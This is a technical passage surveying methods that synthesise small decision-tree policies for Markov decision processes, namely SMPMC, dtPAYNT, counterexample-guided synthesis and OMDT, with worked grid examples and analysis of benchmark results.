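For the beetle with three possible starting corners, suppose Z3 first proposes west on red, east on green, east on blue and north on yellow. This policy works from the south-west corner. Z3 now fixes these four directions and searches for a starting corner where viable is false. It finds the south-east corner, from which the beetle never reaches the target. Z3 adds a constraint that rules out this policy and possibly others, then proposes east on red, north on green, east on blue and north on yellow. It finds no starting corner where viable is false, so this policy is a solution.

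The search for a bad environment uses the same theory solver with the bound reversed. Z3 now looks for an assignment that makes viable false, so the theory solver has Storm compute the lowest value of the remaining MDP. If that value is at least the threshold ν, the policy succeeds in every environment still under consideration, and the theory solver reports a conflict. One computation can therefore rule out many environments at once. The bound may again be loose, because a run in the relaxed MDP can switch between environments. The lowest value may then be below ν even though the policy succeeds in every fixed environment, and Z3 has to assign more of the environment parameters before the theory solver can report a conflict.

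### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The older way to combine an SMT solver with a model checker is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The solver proposes a complete candidate and the model checker evaluates it. If the candidate fails, the method looks for the part responsible and excludes all candidates that share it. Without this step, it would have to check the candidates one by one.

*Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (Češka, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) applied this to probabilistic programs with holes, each with a few possible fillings. In the paper's small example, the holes are X, Y and Z. The program starts in state 0 and moves to state X or state Y with probability 0.5 each. From state 1 it moves to state 1 + Z, and once in state 2 or 3, it stays there. X can be 1 or 2, Y can be 1 or 3, and Z can be 1 or 2, but X and Y may not both be 1,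 which leaves six programs. The probability of reaching state 3 must be at most 0.4.

Suppose the solver proposes X = 1, Y = 3 and Z = 2. Since Y = 3, half of all runs reach state 3 in the first step, and the program fails whatever the other two holes contain. The ideal conflict is therefore Y = 3 alone, which excludes four of the six programs. But the program's first command contains both X and Y, so a counterexample made of whole commands gives the conflict "X = 1 and Y = 3", which excludes only two. The underlying weakness, as Češka and colleagues point out, is that the verifier receives only one candidate and has no information about the other options for its holes.

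SMPMC has this information because its theory solver checks partial assignments. If Z3 assigns Y = 3 first, the theory solver considers all values of X and Z together and finds that even the best completion reaches state 3 with probability 0.5. X has no value yet, so it cannot be part of the conflict. If Z3 assigns X = 1 before Y = 3, the conflict includes X, because the first move depends on it. The order of assignments therefore affects how much each conflict excludes.

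A lower bound on the probability of success requires more care. On the 3×3 grid, the policy "always go right" leaves the robot stuck against the wall at (2, 0). A counterexample that contains only the moves in (0, 0) and (1, 0) would also exclude policies that succeed by going up at (2, 0), so the counterexample must include the action in that cell too. Češka and colleagues add such states to their counterexamples for this reason. SMPMC needs no separate rule because the cell is reachable, which keeps its parameter in the conflict.

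Andriushchenko and colleagues note that finding a counterexample of minimal size is NP-complete. Their synthesis tool PAYNT instead uses a greedy method, which starts with no parameters and adds more until they explain the failure. SMPMC leaves parameters without a value out of the conflict from the start, and its reachability rule removes some of the others with little computation. Heck and colleagues give this as one of the two advantages of their method. The other is that it avoids testing each policy on every environment explicitly, which a method that evaluates complete candidates has to do.

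How many candidates a counterexample excludes also depends on the threshold. Češka and colleagues tested a network intrusion model with 6.8 million candidates, in which the goal is to minimise the expected time to reach a target node. When they required a time of 70% of the best achievable, their method proved this impossible 2,200 times faster than checking the candidates one by one. At 90% it was only 5 times faster. When a requirement is nearly achievable, a candidate's failure depends on many of its choices, so the conflicts become large and each excludes fewer candidates.

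### Where the tree formula enters

For trees, SMPMC has one controllable parameter d(s) for the action in each state s, or for each observation if the agent cannot see the whole state. The tree formula becomes part of τ, and one equation per state connects the two:

d(s) = f₀(s)

Here f₀ is the root node's function from the tree encoding. The predicate viable takes the parameters d(s) and the environment's parameters as arguments, but not the variables for leaves, features, thresholds and children. Z3 handles those variables, and Storm receives an MDP with some actions missing, without the reasons for their absence.

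For example, take the 3×3 grid with a three-node tree and a threshold of 4.5 expected steps. Fewer steps are better, so a conflict arises when the lowest possible expected number of steps exceeds 4.5. Suppose Z3 has assigned the test x ≥ 2 to the root and the action "right" to the leaf for column 2. The function equations then give d(2, 0) = right and d(2, 1) = right. The other leaf has no action yet, so the actions for the six cells in columns 0 and 1 are still open.

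This tree cannot succeed, but Storm finds no problem. In the remaining MDP, the robot can go up in column 0 and then right along the top row, which takes the optimal 4.44 steps. No completion of the tree allows this, since all six open cells belong to the same leaf and must have the same action. Z3 has to try the four actions for that leaf:

| Action in columns 0 and 1 | Where the robot gets stuck | Conflict |
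|---|---|---|
| right | (2, 0) | right in (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) |
| up | (0, 2) | up in (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) |
| left | (0, 0) | left in (0, 0) |
| down | (0, 0) | down in (0, 0) |

These conflicts concern only the actions, so they remain useful when Z3 changes the tree. The first conflict excludes every policy that goes right along the whole bottom row, which is 1,024 of the 65,536 memoryless policies and 7 of the 52 that fit in a three-node tree. Z3 can also trace the conflicts back through the function equations and learn that this root test and this right-hand leaf cannot be used together.

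Pruning seems to be weak until the tree variables have fixed the actions in many states. This is an inference from the design, as Heck and colleagues do not discuss it. By their definition, C[η] could leave out an action that no remaining tree uses, but finding such actions would require extra solver calls. Their implementation stores the parameter values that each action requires, which suggests that it only compares these with the values assigned so far. Even these extra calls would not help in the grid example, because each of the four actions is still possible in each open cell, and C[η] does not record that the cells must share an action.

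The threshold makes this worse because, when the aim is a small tree, the threshold is usually somewhat below the optimal value, so the unrestricted MDP passes the check at the start of the search. If no small tree is good enough, the solver has to prove it from conflicts found deeper in the search, after the tree has ruled out the better policies.

The running times give mixed support for the inference. SMPMC took 604 seconds to prove that no three-node tree is good enough for the model drone-4-2, while PAYNT's counterexample-guided method took 11 seconds. Checking partial assignments apparently brought little benefit there. But for refuel-06, SMPMC took 80 seconds to rule out nine-node trees and PAYNT took 216. Knowing how many nodes or actions Z3 had fixed when the conflicts arose would settle the question, but Heck and colleagues do not report this.

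## Trees of fixed shape and search by splitting the candidates

SMPMC searches for a tree that meets a threshold, using Z3 to direct the search. dtPAYNT searches for the best tree up to a given depth. It fixes the shape of the tree in advance, divides the candidates into sets, and uses Storm and Z3 to decide which sets it can discard. Before each Storm run, it also makes extra solver calls, which SMPMC seems to avoid, to remove the actions that none of the remaining trees would take.

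### An encoding without child indices

For depth k, dtPAYNT starts from the complete tree with 2ᵏ − 1 inner nodes and 2ᵏ leaves. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this a tree template. It has three kinds of unknowns:

- D_m is the feature that inner node m tests.
- B_m is the threshold at inner node m.
- A_n is the action at leaf n.

The template can also represent smaller trees, because some of its tests can be redundant. A template of depth k has 3 · 2ᵏ − 2 unknowns, which is 22 for a complete tree of depth 3. SMPMC needs 75 for the same 15 nodes, because it also has to find each node's children. For thin trees, the template needs more unknowns than SMPMC. A chain with 15 nodes has depth 7, and the template for that depth has 382 unknowns.

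A state goes left if the tested feature is at most the threshold, and right otherwise. The condition that state s reaches leaf n has one part for every inner node m on the path to n and every feature j:

sel(s, n): D_m = j ⇒ s[j] ≤ B_m, if the path goes left at m

sel(s, n): D_m = j ⇒ s[j] > B_m, if the path goes right at m

Only one feature can be the tested one, so at each node all but one of these implications are trivially true. Take the 3×3 grid with a tree of depth 2, the cell (1, 2), and the leaf that one reaches by going left at the root r and then right at its child m. The condition is

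(D_r = x ⇒ 1 ≤ B_r) and (D_r = y ⇒ 2 ≤ B_r) and (D_m = x ⇒ 1 > B_m) and (D_m = y ⇒ 2 > B_m)

The next formula requires the tree to choose action a in state s. Whichever leaf the state reaches has to name that action:

act(s, a): for every leaf n, sel(s, n) ⇒ A_n = a

The full formula for a policy σ joins these conditions over all states and adds the range of every unknown:

pol(F, σ): every unknown has a value that F allows, and act(s, σ(s)) holds for every state s

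Here F is a set of candidate trees, written as a list of allowed values for each unknown. For example, F might allow only the thresholds 0 and 1 at the root and leave the other unknowns unrestricted. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some tree in F represents σ. As in the earlier mapping tasks, the formula leaves out goal states and the states that σ never reaches.

dtPAYNT adds a random action to every state, which picks one of the available actions with equal probability. If a leaf names an action that is unavailable in some state, the tree takes the random action there. This saves the tree from having to describe when each action is available. The random action cannot raise the best value over all policies, but it can help a small tree a great deal. On the 3×3 grid, no single direction gets the robot to the exit, but a single leaf with the random action gets it there in 30 steps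 on average. The price is that such a policy is no longer deterministic, and a person who reads the tree has to know that some of its leaves mean "pick anything available".

### The size of the formula

Written out in full, the conditions for reaching leaves contain

states × leaves × depth × features

implications. The largest model that Andriushchenko and colleagues used to compare dtPAYNT with other tools, rabin, has 10,241 states and 19 variables. If every state must be covered, this gives

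depth 3: 10,241 × 8 × 3 × 19 ≈ 4.7 million

depth 8: 10,241 × 256 × 8 × 19 ≈ 400 million

Many of these implications are identical, because each depends on the state only through the value of one feature, and leaves share the upper part of their paths. A solver can store each different implication once. For the eight cells of the grid and a tree of depth 2, the 128 implications include only 36 different ones. If each of rabin's variables had ten values, there would be fewer than 100,000 different implications at depth 8. But the formula would still need one condition for every pair of a state and a leaf, which is 2.6 million conditions, each joining 152 of the shared implications. The number of leaves doubles with every level, so the formula grows much faster with depth than with the number of states or features.

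A January 2025 version of the paper used a larger encoding, with a separate threshold for every feature at every node. For rabin at depth 3, this gives 148 unknowns instead of 22. In that version, Andriushchenko and colleagues also reported that, for mapping alone, Z3 could find trees up to depth 8 for given policies on models with up to 6,000 states. The computation required grew exponentially with depth, and when no small tree existed, Z3 often timed out while looking for a larger one.

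The template can also include tests other than thresholds on the model's own variables. For example, each test that Volk and colleagues added for the *Orchard* game acts as an extra feature with two values.

### The search

dtPAYNT keeps a stack of candidate sets and remembers the best tree found so far. At the start, the stack holds one set, which contains all trees of the template. Each round goes as follows:

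1. Take a set F from the stack.
2. Build a relaxed MDP, which keeps action a in state s only if at least one tree in F takes a in s.
3. Let Storm compute the best policy σ for this MDP, and its value.
4. If this value is no better than that of the best tree so far, discard F.
5. Otherwise, let Z3 check whether a tree in F represents σ. If one does, store it as the new best tree and discard F.
6. If none does, split F into two smaller sets and put both on the stack.

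Step 4 is safe because no tree in F can have a better value than σ, which is also why the conflicts in SMPMC are safe. Step 5 is safe because a tree that represents σ reaches this bound, so it is the best tree in F. Step 6 is necessary because the relaxed MDP, as in SMPMC, treats each state separately and can contain policies that no tree in F represents.

To decide which actions to keep, dtPAYNT uses Z3 to check whether act(s, a) is satisfiable within F for every state-action pair. For rabin there are 174,097 such pairs. Each query covers a single state, so it is far smaller than the formula for a whole policy. The queries give a tighter bound, but dtPAYNT has to repeat them for every new set.

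The search always ends if given enough time, because a template can be filled in only finitely many ways. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until each set contains a single tree, whose relaxed MDP is its Markov chain. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the final tree has the best value of any tree in the template. The worst case would take far too long even for small models, so the search is practical only if its splits let it discard large sets early.

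### Unsatisfiable cores and pairs of trees

When σ fits no tree in F, Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that is contradictory on its own. The core identifies a few states whose required actions no tree in F can produce together. Andriushchenko and colleagues call these critical states. In their experiments the core was often tiny, and cores with only two state-leaf pairs were not unusual.

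A formula can have many cores, but a contradiction among states that the agent rarely visits is little help in finding a better tree. dtPAYNT therefore adds the states one at a time, in breadth-first order from the initial state, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. It takes the core from this shorter formula, so the critical states tend to lie near the initial state. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several other orders and found breadth-first the most robust.

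Suppose dtPAYNT is searching for a tree of depth 1 and Storm returns the irregular optimal policy for the 3×3 grid, which needs a tree of at least 11 nodes to reproduce in all eight cells. Under this policy the robot goes right at (0, 0), up at (1, 0), right at (1, 1) and up at (2, 1). No tree of depth 1 can reproduce even the first three of these actions. Any test of y sends (0, 0) and (1, 0) to the same leaf, and any test of x sends (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the same leaf, but the two cells in each pair need different actions.

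The core shows where the policy and the template clash, but dtPAYNT also has to decide which unknown to split. For this it looks for two trees in F that differ in exactly one unknown and together cover the policy on the critical states, in the sense that at least one of them takes the right action in each. Andriushchenko and colleagues call such trees harmonising. To find them, they give Z3 a second copy of all unknowns, marked with a prime, and a new unknown h for the number of the one that may differ:

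for each unknown xᵢ: h ≠ i ⇒ xᵢ = xᵢ′

for each critical state s: act(s, σ(s)) or act′(s, σ(s))

In the grid, Z3 might return two trees that both have "right" on the left leaf and "up" on the right leaf, with different thresholds:

| Critical state | Policy from Storm | Tree with x ≤ 0 | Tree with x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | right | right | right |
| (1, 0) | up | up | right |
| (1, 1) | right | up | right |

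The two trees differ in the threshold, so dtPAYNT splits its allowed values into two sets, such as {0} and {1, 2}, with one tree in each. It also has Storm evaluate both trees, in case one beats the best tree so far. The tree with x ≤ 0 sends the robot up column 1 until it gets stuck against the top wall. The tree with x ≤ 1 is the tidy optimal policy, which takes 4.44 steps. In the next two rounds, Storm finds that no tree in either new set can beat 4.44 steps, and dtPAYNT discards both sets. After three rounds, the search has found the best tree of depth 1 and proved that it is the best.

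This took some luck, because Z3 could equally have returned the tree with x ≤ 0 and the same tree with "right" on both leaves. Neither reaches the exit, so the search would have had to continue with two sets and no useful tree.

Ideally, σ is no longer a policy of either relaxed MDP after the split, so Storm has to find a different one. Andriushchenko and colleagues cannot guarantee this. In the grid, for example, when the threshold is fixed at 0 but the feature and both leaf actions are still open, there is a tree for each cell and each action that takes that action in that cell, so the relaxed MDP has not changed. It begins to shrink only after several splits, which makes the trees found along the way more important.

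A harmonising pair does not always exist, because a policy may clash with the template in several places at once. When there is no such pair, dtPAYNT splits on an arbitrary unknown from the core, though this was hardly ever necessary in practice.

### Finding a good tree and proving that it is the best

The maze from the first section shows how much work a proof of optimality takes. Its unique optimal policy takes an expected 12.8 steps and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes an expected 13.3 steps. The depth-2 tree tests x ≤ 0 at the root and y ≤ 0 at the left child. It steers the robot away from a staircase of walls in the upper left corner, so its poor handling of the cells inside the staircase does little harm. In the cell (1, 2), for example, it sends the robot right, into a wall, and the robot stays there until a slip carries it upwards.

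In a simplified run of the search for depth 2, Storm first returns the optimal policy, which needs 12.8 steps, and Z3 finds that no tree of depth 2 can represent it. The search then splits the trees into those that go up in the initial cell and those that go right, and keeps splitting this way. Suppose it soon finds the tree with 13.3 steps. It can then discard a set of trees only if the relaxed MDP for that set needs at least 13.3 steps. The first relaxed MDP needs only 12.8, and every set with a value between these two numbers must be split further. The 3×3 grid had no such gap because a tree of depth 1 attains the best value of any policy, so the proof followed immediately.

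Such gaps are typical of small trees, and there are many candidates to exclude. The maze has two coordinates, each from 0 to 4, and five actions, including the random one, so the template of depth 2 can be filled in 625,000 ways and the template of depth 4 in about 10²⁶.

If the specification only sets a value threshold, the search can stop at the first tree that meets it, even if that tree is not the best. Proving that no tree of the given depth meets the threshold still requires the whole search.

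dtPAYNT has two further devices for finding good trees early. It goes through the depths in order, starting with a single leaf, because good trees are easier to find among the small ones and a good tree allows the search to discard more sets later. For a total time t and a maximum depth k, each smaller depth gets at most t/(2k). With 20 minutes and depth 8, that is 75 seconds for each of the depths 0 to 7, and at least ten minutes for depth 8. The search can therefore leave a depth before it has finished with it. When it moves one level deeper, it first tries the trees whose upper levels copy the best tree so far.

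dtPAYNT chooses among trees within the depth limit by the value of their policies. After the search, it deletes nodes that no state can reach and merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, but it does not otherwise try to reduce the number of nodes.

### The comparison with OMDT

OMDT, the tool from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), solves the same problem with a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that describes both the tree and the MDP. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the two tools on 21 models, 11 of them from the work on OMDT, at every depth from 1 to 8. Each tool had 20 minutes and one processor core for each of the 168 instances.

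They also adapted the models to OMDT, whose implementation requires every action to be available in every state. Where a state lacked an action, they added it with the same effect as the random action. This makes the problems harder and removes one of dtPAYNT's advantages, because every state now has a real choice.

The reported values are normalised so that 0 is the value of the policy that always acts at random and 1 is the value of the optimal policy. On the 3×3 grid, the random policy takes 30 steps and the optimal policy takes 4.44, so a tree that takes 10 steps would have a normalised value of 0.78. If the random policy is very poor, a tree can therefore have a high normalised value and still take many more steps than the optimal policy.

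On the ten smaller models, with fewer than 3,000 pairs of states and actions, the tools performed about equally well. OMDT found slightly better trees on two of them, lake-12 and sys-2. Good trees for both of these models need more than eight levels, so neither tool was near the optimum there. On the 11 larger models, OMDT was not ahead at any depth. Some of the models are:

| Model | Variables | States | State–action pairs | Outcome |
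|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake-12 | 2 | 144 | 720 | OMDT slightly better |
| sys-2 | 8 | 256 | 2,560 | OMDT slightly better |
| inventory | 1 | 101 | 10,201 | OMDT keeps up |
| resource | 7 | 3,292 | 16,460 | dtPAYNT far better |
| pnueli | 3 | 1,950 | 122,850 | dtPAYNT far better |
| csma | 11 | 7,959 | 135,303 | dtPAYNT far better |

In the last three, dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT hardly improved on the best tree with a single leaf. Greater depth usually improved dtPAYNT's results but often worsened OMDT's. The best possible value never falls with depth, because a deeper tree can represent everything a shallower one can. OMDT's results got worse because its program became too large to solve well in 20 minutes.

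Most runs of both tools hit the 20-minute time limit. dtPAYNT had not worked through all its candidate sets, and OMDT had not closed the gap between the value of its best tree and its upper bound. The comparison therefore shows which tool finds better trees within that limit, and dtPAYNT is clearly ahead on larger models, but it mostly does not show how good the best tree of a given depth is. If dtPAYNT returns a tree of depth 3 with a normalised value of 0.8, another tree of depth 3 may well be better. The paper gives no count of the runs that finished, but the original log files are public in *Artifact supplement for "Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis"* (2025).

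An unfinished run proves that no other tree has a higher value only if its tree has a normalised value of 1, which means that it matches the best policy of any kind. A shallower tree with the same value may still exist unless the search has finished the smaller depths.

OMDT is also no longer the strongest MILP method. The method in *SPOT* (2025) is faster and finds optimal or nearly optimal trees on problems where OMDT fails or takes far too long, so beating OMDT does not show that a method beats MILP methods in general.

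### Models with up to a million states

Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran dtPAYNT on much larger models, with depths from 0 to 4 and without the changes they had made for OMDT. They selected these results to illustrate their main observations (the node counts here include leaves):

| Model | States | Normalised value | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-20 | 1 million | 1 | 1 | 547 s |
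| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 1 | 1 | 103 s |
| firewire-f-36 | 212,000 | 1 | 29 | 531 s |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 0.76 | 13 | 1,360 s |
| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 0.85 | 17 | 3,135 s |

The last two times exceed the 20 minutes that the paper gives as the limit for all experiments, and it does not explain why.

These problems are easier than they look from the number of states, because an optimal policy often visits only a small part of the model, and many of the states it does visit offer no choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues removed the states that an optimal policy never reaches and those with a single action, which left 376 of the 212,000 states for firewire-f-36 and 1,147 of the 1.1 million for firewire-t-3-600. The formula for such a policy only has to cover the remaining states.

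For ij-20, 624,000 states remained, but almost any policy will do. The model describes a protocol in which several processes hold tokens and a scheduler decides who moves next, until only one token is left. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) examined the same protocol with ten processes and found that it reaches this state with probability 1 under every scheduler. They also found that in pnueli-zuck-5 the best achievable probability is 1 from every reachable state, and that a single rule is enough to attain it. The results on these two models are therefore weak evidence that dtPAYNT can search a large space of trees. They still have some value, because a mapping tool that receives an arbitrary optimal policy cannot detect that the choices are irrelevant. For ij-20, dtControl produced a tree with 393,000 inner nodes.

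The result for firewire-f-36 is more informative, because acting at random is not optimal there. dtPAYNT found an optimal tree of depth 4. dtControl's tree for the same model has depth 7 but two fewer inner nodes, so the shallowest tree is not always the smallest. For pacman-30 and firewire-t-3-600, it is not known whether better trees of depth 4 exist. When a model needs a deep tree, dtPAYNT can still improve parts of a tree that another tool has built. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a separate method.

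### An outside test

Kinská and colleagues ran dtPAYNT on 38 benchmarks, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. The task was harder than in the comparison with OMDT because the tree's value had to be within a small tolerance of the optimum. A tree with a normalised value of 0.85, like the one for firewire-t-3-600, would usually have counted as a failure. dtPAYNT solved 15 of the 38 within 20 minutes. In nine cases its tree was larger than the best one from Kinská and colleagues' own tool, which builds trees heuristically and then uses Storm to check their value.

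Many of the failures came from a lack of memory. Kinská and colleagues allowed 16 GB, whereas the machine in the original experiments had 380 GB. When they raised the limit to 128 GB, most of these runs timed out, but a few succeeded, including a firewire model with 212,000 states that finished in about 260 seconds.

They also found trees that were provably smaller than some of dtPAYNT's, although they had expected dtPAYNT to return the smallest tree possible. They contacted its developers, who recommended another version that performed better but still had the problem. Kinská and colleagues suspect an internal time limit or a bug. A time limit would fit the published design, which gives each of the smaller depths only a fraction of the total search time. Another likely reason is that dtPAYNT maximises value up to a given depth and does not minimise the number of nodes. Some of the nine smaller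 trees may also be smaller because the tool by Kinská and colleagues has more tests to choose from, including conditions from the model's own description.

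## Measured limits on node count and model size

dtPAYNT bounds the depth of a tree, so its results do not show how much work each additional node adds. SMPMC fixes the node count, and Heck and colleagues ran it separately for N = 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15. Each run had one processor core, 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. Fifteen nodes is the largest size they tried, and nothing in the method rules out 17.

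### Robust trees for 14 models

In the main experiment, a single tree had to meet the threshold in every environment of a model. Combining 14 models with eight sizes gave 112 instances. SMPMC decided 77 of them, finding a tree in 40 and proving that none exists in 37. The monolithic baseline, in which Z3 also has to solve the value equations, decided 24.

The table gives SMPMC's times in seconds. A tick means it found a tree, a cross means it proved that none exists, and a dash means it gave no result. The state counts come from tests of the same models without trees, and some are missing.

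| Model | States | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover-1000-bf | 17,003 | ✓ 5.7 | ✓ 13 | ✓ 9.2 | ✓ 12 | ✓ 15 | ✓ 17 | ✓ 28 | ✓ 23 |
| pacman-6 | 1,296 | ✗ 5.9 | ✓ 13 | ✓ 35 | ✓ 55 | ✓ 65 | ✓ 185 | ✓ 695 | ✓ 840 |
| obstacles-10-6-skip-easy-bf | 783 | ✗ 4.1 | ✓ 5.6 | ✓ 14 | ✓ 183 | ✓ 71 | ✓ 66 | ✓ 47 | ✓ 104 |
| avoid-8-2-bf | | ✗ 9.9 | ✓ 1,191 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
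| obstacles-demo | 83 | ✗ 2.5 | ✗ 5.3 | ✓ 78 | ✓ 11 | ✓ 88 | ✓ 710 | ✓ 1,266 | ✓ 709 |
| rocks-6-4 | 2,736 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 16 | ✓ 249 | ✓ 216 | ✓ 1,135 | – | ✓ 1,192 | – |
| rocks-6-4-signal | | ✗ 1.3 | ✗ 11 | ✓ 628 | – | – | – | – | – |
| refuel-04 | 145 | ✗ 0.5 | ✗ 0.6 | ✗ 1.2 | ✓ 1.6 | ✓ 1.9 | ✓ 6.0 | ✓ 3.7 | ✓ 5.4 |
| mem_2_obstacles-2-3 | | ✗ 0.5 | ✗ 0.7 | ✗ 0.8 | ✗ 1.1 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 3.1 | ✗ 11 | ✓ 4.5 |
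| mem_3_obstacles-3-3 | | ✗ 0.6 | ✗ 0.5 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 0.9 | ✗ 1.7 | ✗ 3.1 | ✗ 30 | ✗ 116 |
| catch-5 | 625 | ✗ 1.3 | ✗ 3.4 | ✗ 33 | ✗ 749 | – | – | – | – |
| dpm-switch-q10-big-bf | 8,767 | ✗ 7.1 | ✗ 407 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| uav-roz | 7,903 | ✗ 18 | ✗ 104 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| uav-operator-roz-workload-bf | 9,007 | ✗ 16 | ✗ 58 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

SMPMC decided all 28 instances with one or three nodes and 49 of the 84 larger ones, including seven of the 14 with 15 nodes. The 15-node figure makes the method look stronger than it is. SMPMC found a 15-node tree for six models, but five of these have much smaller trees that also meet the threshold. For rover-1000-bf, a single leaf is enough. Only mem_2_obstacles-2-3 needs all 15 nodes. For the seventh model, mem_3_obstacles-3-3, SMPMC proved that 15 nodes are too few. Heck and colleagues do not list state counts for these last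 two models, but the model names suggest very small grids, and even the baseline solved mem_3_obstacles-3-3 at every size.

The total of 77 is too low in another respect. With padding, a success at one size implies a success at every larger size. This settles 13 of the 35 undecided instances, for avoid-8-2-bf and the two rocks models. The other 22 remain open, and all belong to the last four models in the table.

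Increasing N from 1 until a run succeeded would have produced a provably smallest tree for each of the nine models with a tree in the table, taking between 4 seconds and 20 minutes in total per model. For the last four models, it would have given only a lower bound of five or nine nodes before the next run hit its limit.

The baseline decided 24 instances, 22 of them from refuel-04 and the two "mem" models. SMPMC also decided all 24 and was faster on each, by a factor of 1.3 to 256. Keeping the value equations out of the formula therefore helps much more on some models than on others.

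### The five-node policy for Rocks-6-4

Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on the rock-collecting model from a 2024 study of families of MDPs. That study noted that a single policy works for every placement of the rocks, but its algorithm, which searched for memoryless policies of any shape, could not find one. SMPMC found one, a five-node tree, in 249 seconds.

Suppose that columns and rows run from 1 to 6, starting at the bottom left. With the tree's two tests, x ≥ 6 and y ≥ 2, the following assignment of its three actions takes the agent through the whole grid:

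- In the right-hand column (x ≥ 6), go up.
- Elsewhere, if y ≥ 2, go left.
- In the rest of the bottom row, go down.

No leaf assigns the action "right", so the policy relies on the 10% chance that the agent slips to the left of its intended direction. In the bottom row, the agent tries to go down and stays against the wall until it slips. Each slip moves it one cell to the right, so it takes an average of ten steps per cell. In the right-hand column, it climbs until a slip sends it into the row it has reached. It crosses that row to the left, moving down a row whenever it slips. At the left wall, it stays there until slips carry it down to the bottom row, where the cycle repeats.

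The top left corner is the hardest cell to reach. From the second row of the right-hand column, the agent has to make four upward moves without slipping, wait at the top for a slip into the top row, and then make four moves to the left without slipping. It succeeds with probability 0.9⁸, about 43%, in each round. The number of rounds is unlimited, so the agent visits the corner, and every other cell, with probability 1.

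Requiring a small tree seems to have made it easier to find a robust policy. When Heck and colleagues asked for any robust memoryless policy, SMPMC gave no result for rocks-6-4, pacman-6 or obstacles-demo. When they required a small tree, it found trees of three to five nodes for all three in 13 to 249 seconds. There are about 10³²⁹ memoryless policies for rocks-6-4, and only a tiny fraction of them fit in five nodes. The tables do not give the value thresholds, so part of the difference could come from the two experiments using different thresholds.

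### Trees for a single environment

Heck and colleagues also tested trees that had to work in only one environment, where the agent may not see the full state. Here they could compare SMPMC with PAYNT's counterexample-guided synthesis, in which the solver proposes complete candidates. On 64 tree instances from eight models, the counterexample-guided method decided 47, SMPMC 46 and the baseline 31. (The paper's totals of 54 for each of the first two methods include eight instances about implementation cost, which involve no trees.)

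Two of the eight models are trivial. grid-avoid-4-0.1 has only four memoryless policies and nrp-8 has 256, and a single leaf meets the threshold for both. All three methods solved them at every size, usually in less than a second. These two models account for 16 of the instances that each method decided, more than half of the baseline's 31.

These are some of the times for the other six models, in seconds:

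| Model | States | N | Outcome | SMPMC | Counterexample-guided | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-alex | 15 | 5 | no tree | 0.6 | 2.1 | – |
| maze-alex | 15 | 7 | tree | 1.0 | 5.6 | 512 |
| refuel-06 | 208 | 9 | no tree | 80 | 216 | 617 |
| refuel-06 | 208 | 11 | tree | 39 | 49 | 510 |
| refuel-06 | 208 | 15 | tree | 58 | 257 | 368 |
| rocks-12 | 6,553 | 5 | tree | 58 | 45 | – |
| rocks-12 | 6,553 | 13 | tree | 1,703 | 421 | – |
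| drone-4-1 | 1,226 | 5 | no tree | 419 | 418 | – |
| drone-4-2 | 1,226 | 3 | no tree | 604 | 11 | – |
| drone-8-2 | 13,042 | 3 | no tree | – | 118 | – |

Neither of the two leading methods is better overall. SMPMC was usually faster on maze-alex and refuel-06, while the counterexample-guided method was faster on rocks-12 with five or more nodes and on most of the drone instances. SMPMC has the clear advantage of handling several environments at once, which the counterexample-guided tool does not support. Heck and colleagues did not compare SMPMC with dtPAYNT.

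All three methods soon stopped making progress on the drone models. Nobody knows whether a seven-node tree is good enough for drone-4-1, or whether a five-node tree is good enough for the other two drone models.

### State count, proofs and extra nodes

The number of states is a poor guide to whether SMPMC will succeed. It solved rover-1000-bf, which has about 17,000 states, at N = 15 in 23 seconds. On catch-5, which has only 625 states, it took 1.3, 3.4, 33 and 749 seconds at the first four sizes and gave no result at N = 9. This comparison is a little unfair because a single leaf is enough for the rover, so drone-4-1 and drone-4-2 make a better pair. Both have 1,226 states, and SMPMC proved for both that three nodes are too few, but the proof took 14 seconds for one and 604 seconds for the other.

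The number of memoryless policies does not predict success either. SMPMC found trees of every size from 5 to 15 nodes for rocks-12, which has about 10¹⁰⁷⁶ policies, but found none with more than 5 nodes for drone-4-1, which has about 10¹¹⁴.

The state count affects how long each call to Storm takes. In the tests without trees, SMPMC took about 14 milliseconds per iteration on a model with 20,880 states and about 1.5 milliseconds on one with 783. At these rates, it could run roughly 130,000 iterations in 30 minutes on the larger model and 1.2 million on the smaller one. The time per iteration does not determine how many iterations a problem needs, and Heck and colleagues do not report that number for the tree experiments. They write that many of the models in the robust experiment have more than 20,000 states, but the largest count they list for any of the 14 models is the rover's 17,003.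 They do not list the count for avoid-8-2-bf, which may well be larger.

Showing that a tree is the smallest possible requires a proof that no tree with two fewer nodes works. SMPMC determined a smallest tree of at least three nodes for 11 models, and this proof took longer than finding the tree for only two of them, refuel-06 and mem_2_obstacles-2-3. For refuel-06, SMPMC took 80 seconds for the proof at N = 9 and 39 seconds to find a tree at N = 11, and the other two methods also spent longer on the proof. These two models have the largest minimum sizes, 11 and 15 nodes, while the minimum for the other nine is between three and seven. Proofs may therefore become the main obstacle as trees grow, although two models are not much evidence.

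Allowing more nodes than necessary can also make the search much slower. Besides the gaps at 11 and 15 nodes for rocks-6-4, SMPMC found a five-node tree for rocks-6-4-signal but nothing at any larger size. On pacman-6, the time rose from 13 seconds at three nodes to 840 seconds at 15. Extra nodes sometimes speed up the search, though. In obstacles-demo, the smallest tree has five nodes and took 78 seconds to find, while a seven-node tree took 11 seconds.

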